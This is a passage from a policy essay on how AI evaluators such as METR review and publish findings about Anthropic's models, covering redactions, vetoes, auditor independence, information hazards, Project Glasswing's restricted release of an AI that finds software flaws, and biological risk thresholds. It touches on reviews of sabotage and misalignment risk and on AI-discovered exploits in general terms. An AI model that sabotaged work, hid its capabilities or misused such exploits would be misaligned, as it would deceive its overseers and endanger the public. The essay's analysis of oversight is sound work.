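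Anthropic had labelled four of the five cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR thought one of those four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It found all five cuts reasonable overall, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. This review is useful because readers who see only a black bar and a label can't check whether the label is accurate.

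A review in May shows why it matters that someone can see the evidence behind a public claim. Anthropic had surveyed 16 of its staff about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none believed the model met this threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five people had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned from Anthropic's private answers that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

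METR also saw the survey form. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so even if all of them had chosen it, they could have believed the chance was 40%. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed its criticism of the evidence, which was the more useful half of the review.

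### Deeper access, less published evidence

Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May reviews. It could also veto a third, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on October 20 under terms that predated its new access to the company. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article in Japanese, reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement.

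The first major assessment with that access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed on November 5. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

| METR publication in 2026 | Could a company block it? | What companies removed from it |
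|---|---|---|
| March review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Yes | METR reworded one minor point |
| May review of Anthropic's section on automated research | Yes | Nothing |
| May report on four companies | No, but each could withdraw earlier | Some supporting details |
| October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Yes | Nothing |
| November assessment of research at Anthropic | No | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

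Anthropic gave up its veto, yet the public saw less of METR's evidence, most likely because the November team had deeper access. That team saw extensive internal data, while Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from a report that Anthropic had already written. An evaluator can publish less of its reasoning when more of it depends on secret material.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates one company's research could help another company do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion is most valuable when evidence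 is ambiguous, but nobody outside the two organisations can give one here.

An agreement could require Alder to restore text redacted for commercial reasons after two years, with exceptions for dangerous material. At the current pace of algorithmic improvement, developers will by then need only about an eighth as much computing power for the same performance, so many of today's training secrets will be worth little. The restored text would come too late to affect a decision about the model, but readers could use it to check whether Wren's conclusions had been justified, and Wren would know in advance that they would.

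A company can also mislead readers without redacting anything. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

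The public wording was consistent with the estimate, but a reader might have guessed 1.3. The estimate is also far too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

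### What would make a hidden assessment credible?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that the companies' promises to let evaluators into their operations produce useful results. The distinction between access and evidence matters because announcements tend to describe access, such as six people with company laptops and employee-like permissions, while readers need to know how likely those six people would have been to notice a problem and report it.

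Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and then an evaluator clears it as safe. If the evaluator clears 90% of safe models but also 60% of dangerous ones, the reader's estimate should fall only to about 14%. If it clears 10% of dangerous ones, the estimate should fall below 3%. Deep access helps only if it lowers the share of dangerous models that the evaluator clears, and it won't if the evaluator lacks time, looks in the wrong place or believes false answers.

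Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits so that readers can tell how rigorous they were. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Publishing an audit's level would reveal nothing about the model.

Most current work would probably get a low grade. In the May review, for example, METR saw only Anthropic's summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff. METR had no reason to think these were wrong, but a dishonest company could have changed them. An evaluator might be tempted to grade its own work generously, so someone else should grade it.

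The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, addresses the problem by setting minimum working conditions. Its standard for independent evaluations is called AEF-1. According to Charnock and colleagues, the forum says evaluators in embedded assessments should keep full editorial control, and should both declare their conflicts of interest and keep them in check. They should also have no major business dealings with the developer and no reward that depends on the result.

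A veto is incompatible with full editorial control, so METR's March, May and October reviews of Anthropic's reports would not have met that condition, even though Anthropic didn't use its veto. An unused veto can still influence what people write. Narrow redaction rights are easier to reconcile with editorial control. Dario Amodei has proposed letting developers remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings just because they are unfavourable.

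"Commercially sensitive" is the weak point in that list. Alder could lose customers if people learned that its monitoring had failed, so it could call the finding both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. OpenAI had even broader rights in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, where it could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. A neutral reader allowed to see the disputed passage could settle such arguments, but one more person would then know the secret.

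### Pressures on the evaluator

Developers normally see a draft before publication. This catches errors, protects secrets and lets them fix real problems, but it can also keep criticism from being published. After METR sent Anthropic its draft review of the sabotage report in February 2026, Anthropic revised the report, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its updated review.

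METR handled this well by publishing both versions of its review and recommending the one about the report as METR first received it. Readers could see what Anthropic had got wrong and what it had corrected. In its 2025 review, METR published only the final version, but noted that an earlier draft had six significant issues and the final one had three.

The need for future access also affected the Frontier Risk Report. METR acknowledged that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator that depends on the company for access may be too quick to judge an unflattering claim weak.

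METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, but no donor can give METR access to a company's internal models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not one, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

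That objection is a strong reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but a weaker reason to dismiss its reports, since METR has published criticisms that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid. METR also discloses its ties, which helps readers decide how far to trust the judgements they can't check.

Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say between reports. METR (2026) describes rules under which staff may comment on developers only from public information and should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to some ability. Even confirming that METR *lacks* access to something counts as a possible breach, because people could draw conclusions when staff decline to answer the same question about something else. These rules make developers more willing to share secrets, but they also keep some of the best-informed people outside the companies from speaking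 freely in public debate about those companies.

### Evaluators' files in court

A court can override all these publication agreements. In the 2020 Capital One case, the bank argued that its consultant's report on a data breach was legally protected because its lawyers had commissioned it to prepare for lawsuits. The court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, reasoning that the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons anyway.

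Under that reasoning, an AI developer such as Alder would struggle to claim the same protection for a quarterly safety assessment, because the assessment exists to manage risk and not to prepare for a trial. Charnock and colleagues warn that board minutes, incident reports and unredacted reports may become open to legal demands once a developer shares them, which gives its lawyers a reason to advise sharing less.

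Someone suing would especially want private reports like those METR wrote for the four companies, because the reports may contain what the public version left out. A judge can limit the harm from disclosure by allowing only the other side's lawyers and experts to read them. Alder could also let Wren read sensitive documents on a screen without keeping copies, but Wren would have little evidence if Alder later denied what they contained.

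Disclosure in court can sometimes benefit the public. If Alder used an exit clause to suppress a report that its model was unsafe, and the model later hurt people, a lawsuit might be the only way the victims could learn that Alder had known.

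## Findings that are dangerous to share

Developers remove some passages from evaluation reports because competitors could profit from them. If such a passage leaks, the developer bears most of the loss. But leaked evidence that a model can help cause severe harm could hurt the public, and the details that would convince a sceptic are often the ones an attacker needs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this problem its usual name. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, includes three that apply to Wren's finding that Alder's model answered 160 of 200 virus questions correctly:

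- A data hazard is specific information that is dangerous in itself, such as a weapon design. Wren's transcripts are a data hazard.
- An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. If Wren announced which obstacle the model helps people overcome, attackers would know what to ask about.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something, even if it is already known. A headline about Alder's model would encourage people to try it, or to steal it.

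Redaction works well against data hazards but much less well against the other two. Even a one-line statement that a model scored above the danger threshold reveals to other developers that such a model is possible.

### Who hears first

| Who learns of the finding | Who gains time | Who has to take the claim on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | The developer, to add safeguards or delay the release | Nobody, because nobody else knows of it |
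| A government, in classified form | Its agencies, to protect their systems or use the capability | The public, other countries and most other developers |
| Selected defenders | Those defenders and their customers | Everyone else, until the details come out |
| The public | Nobody gets a head start on attackers | Nobody, if the published evidence is complete |

Keeping a finding inside the company makes sense when the company can solve the problem alone, for example by repairing a filter, but it is a poor choice when other companies' models probably have the same ability. Sharing the finding through the classified route gets it to people who can judge the evidence, but they may be slow to warn anyone else. Executive Order 14409 combines this route with the next one, because the government helps choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early.

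A developer can also share a dangerous finding with its competitors. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and worrying capabilities. There appears to be no public record of how often members have used the agreement to report a dangerous capability, or whether any company changed a release as a result.

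Such a warning could help a competitor test for the same ability and prepare safeguards. The competitor would also learn that the ability is within reach, and that knowledge might be worth a lot of money. Alder would therefore find it easier to share a trick that gets around everyone's safeguards than news of a capability that only its own model has. Publishing anonymised counts of what members share would show whether the agreement matters in practice, with almost no risk.

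### Defenders first: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to selected defenders instead of the public, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them.

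About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, joined in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each had to meet the company's security requirements, and that a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible test because fixing a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update, though it does less for a hospital that depends on old software written only for that hospital.

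The American government also influenced the choice. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to an earlier plan to add about 70 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and said it was discussing new partners with the government. The June expansion followed a month later.

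Most of the complaints about exclusion came from Europe. *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, 2026) reports that large American banks got Mythos first, and that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes a POLITICO survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks.

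In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Anthropic agreed in principle around the start of June, but ENISA began testing only in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then it was testing a later version, Mythos 5. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it.

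Where European banks use the same software as everyone else, exclusion probably hurt them less than the complaints suggest, because they receive the same updates once Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw. It hurt them more where they had written their own programs, since nobody else would be checking those. But giving the model to every institution, as Nagel wanted, would have made it much harder to keep away from attackers. Agencies such as ENISA had a stronger claim to access than any single bank, because they could have warned many organisations at once.

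The partners' head start was also short. Anthropic began to widen access in August, when it put Mythos 5 into a security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). On September 3, five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a warning about its hacking abilities. In October, Anthropic moved to three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

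### Ninety days to fix a flaw

People who find flaws in software have faced a similar problem for decades and usually solve it with a deadline. They tell the software's makers privately, then publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. The deadline gives the makers time to write a fix and a reason to hurry. It also limits how long everyone else has to take the finder's word.

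When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore described a few repaired flaws in detail in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* and acknowledged that some of their other claims were hard to verify. They published hashes of the documents describing several unrepaired flaws and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which meant by August 20 for flaws reported by April 7.

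A hash proves that nobody has rewritten the document since April, but not that the flaw it describes is real. It is useful mainly because outsiders can notice if the company never releases the document. The method would also suit other dangerous findings if their details eventually become harmless.

The number of flaws has strained the deadline system. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Many of these projects rely on volunteers. Anthropic wrote in its May progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

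Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported but not confirmed as fixed. If the two sets of figures are comparable, maintainers had fixed about 30 flaws a month since May. At that pace, they would need almost six years to fix the rest. The true pace is probably faster, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Still, many deadlines will pass before a fix exists. Anthropic can then publish details that put users at risk, or wait and leave the public unable to check its claims.

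No software update can make a model's ability to find flaws harmless in attackers' hands, so a patch can't set the date for disclosing that ability. Keeping it secret stops being useful once other developers catch up, and in June Anthropic expected many of them to do so in 6 to 12 months. That forecast gives a rough date after which hiding the general finding protects nobody, even if the details of particular flaws still need protection.

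### HAWK: publishing the whole attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. HAWK was competing to become an American standard and had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a much faster way to attack it.

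Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the finding in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the full method with demonstration code on July 28 (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026).

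The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the original security. This would have removed much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency.

Anthropic could publish everything about its attack on HAWK because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. Publication also quickly settled whether the attack worked. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. The same day, Anthropic announced a second attack, on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES. That attack is far too slow for anyone to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become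 confident that it was right.

If banks had been using HAWK, the code that convinced everyone within hours would have let criminals start attacking them just as fast. Ninety days would have been too short to replace HAWK, since changing a signature scheme across many organisations can take years. Anthropic asked what researchers should do in such a case but left the answer to academics, governments and industry.

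One partial answer is to demonstrate the attack without revealing it. A neutral body could create a new key, keep the secret half, and ask the finder to sign a message it chose. Nobody should be able to sign the message without the secret half, so a valid signature would prove that the attack worked. The method would stay private while users moved to another scheme. But attackers would still learn that a weakness exists, which would make it easier to find. This approach also works only for attacks that are fast enough to carry out.

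### Reporting a biological threshold

Fewer findings in biology can be demonstrated safely, and biology has no fix like a software update that people can install within weeks. Anthropic therefore reports much of what it finds as a judgement about whether a model has reached either of two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could give serious help with known chemical or biological weapons, and a model at CB-2 could do so with new ones.

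Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2 when it released the model in June 2026. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and wrote that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model and concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

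A threshold judgement contains no recipe, and attackers can't learn from it which tasks a model is good at. But a model just below a threshold gets the same label as one far below it. All three versions of Mythos fell short of CB-2, so readers learned more from Anthropic's remark about its confidence in June than from the label.

Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning behind the CB risk determination for Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test more recent than the one that appeared in May with Claude Opus 4.8. Human evaluations may measure the danger better, but another group would struggle to repeat them without its own experts and the same access to the model.

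*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes keeping the two existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the main obstacles to making a weapon. It argues that developers already act before a model crosses a threshold, as Anthropic did when it added protections against CB-2 risks to its Mythos 5 generation. More levels would tell the public more about how close a model is to a red line, but each should have a neutral name, such as a number, because naming the obstacle a model had removed would create the idea hazard that the thresholds avoid.

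### Evidence that is safe to publish

Some evidence about AI assistance in biology can be published in full. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

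The trial is informative because it measured what people could physically do rather than what a model could write. It is also fairly safe to publish, since comparing success rates doesn't show anyone how to do the tasks. But a trial of this size can miss effects that matter. If each group had about 76 people and 10% of the unaided group succeeded, AI would have had to raise the rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The models were also more than a year older than Mythos 5.2, and a trial of novices can't show whether a model would help a well-funded team of experts, which is the concern behind CB-2.

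Researchers can publish reassuring results more comfortably than alarming ones, so the public record may look too favourable, as it does when developers suppress bad reports. Registering each trial in advance, without describing its tasks, would at least let readers count the results that went unpublished.

Reports on models could also be more informative without being more dangerous. Many reports on chemical and biological tests contain too little information for outsiders to judge the tests' quality, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and readers can use it to grade a report.

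*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports that predate it. The paper notes that several developers already give government institutes many details of their evaluations, and argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

Much of the information readers need to judge a test is safe to publish. Besides virologists' scores, Wren could publish who wrote the questions, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what result would have changed its conclusion. None of this would help someone grow a virus. But a checklist of such disclosures can't establish that they are true, and a developer could meet every criterion with a test that was too easy to be informative.

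### When a company asks for trust

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* accuses Anthropic of withholding details and telling people to "trust us". It also rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and calls the launch successful publicity. A company can gain from describing its product as too dangerous to release, because this also advertises the product's power.

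There is good evidence that Mythos was unusually capable. AISI tested it independently and reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison wasn't controlled, but the result is hard to explain as publicity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified.

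The complaint about missing details is stronger. In April, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating of a flaw's severity in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated as high or critical, and confirmed that level of severity for only 62%. At that rate, they would confirm about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws with those ratings. The early sample made the model's ratings look more reliable than they were, and readers could not discover this until Anthropic published the larger one.

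Exaggeration of this kind tends to come out, because maintainers receive the reports and can dispute them. VulnCheck's count includes 245 withdrawn findings, more than the number fixed. Concealment is harder to catch. If a developer found that its model could help design a new pathogen but reported that the model was below the threshold, no maintainer would be able to dispute the claim, and outsiders might learn the truth only from a whistleblower or an attack. Companies should therefore let at least one independent specialist read the full biological results and publish an opinion on whether they support the stated judgement, much as METR did with the passages that Anthropic cut from its sabotage report.
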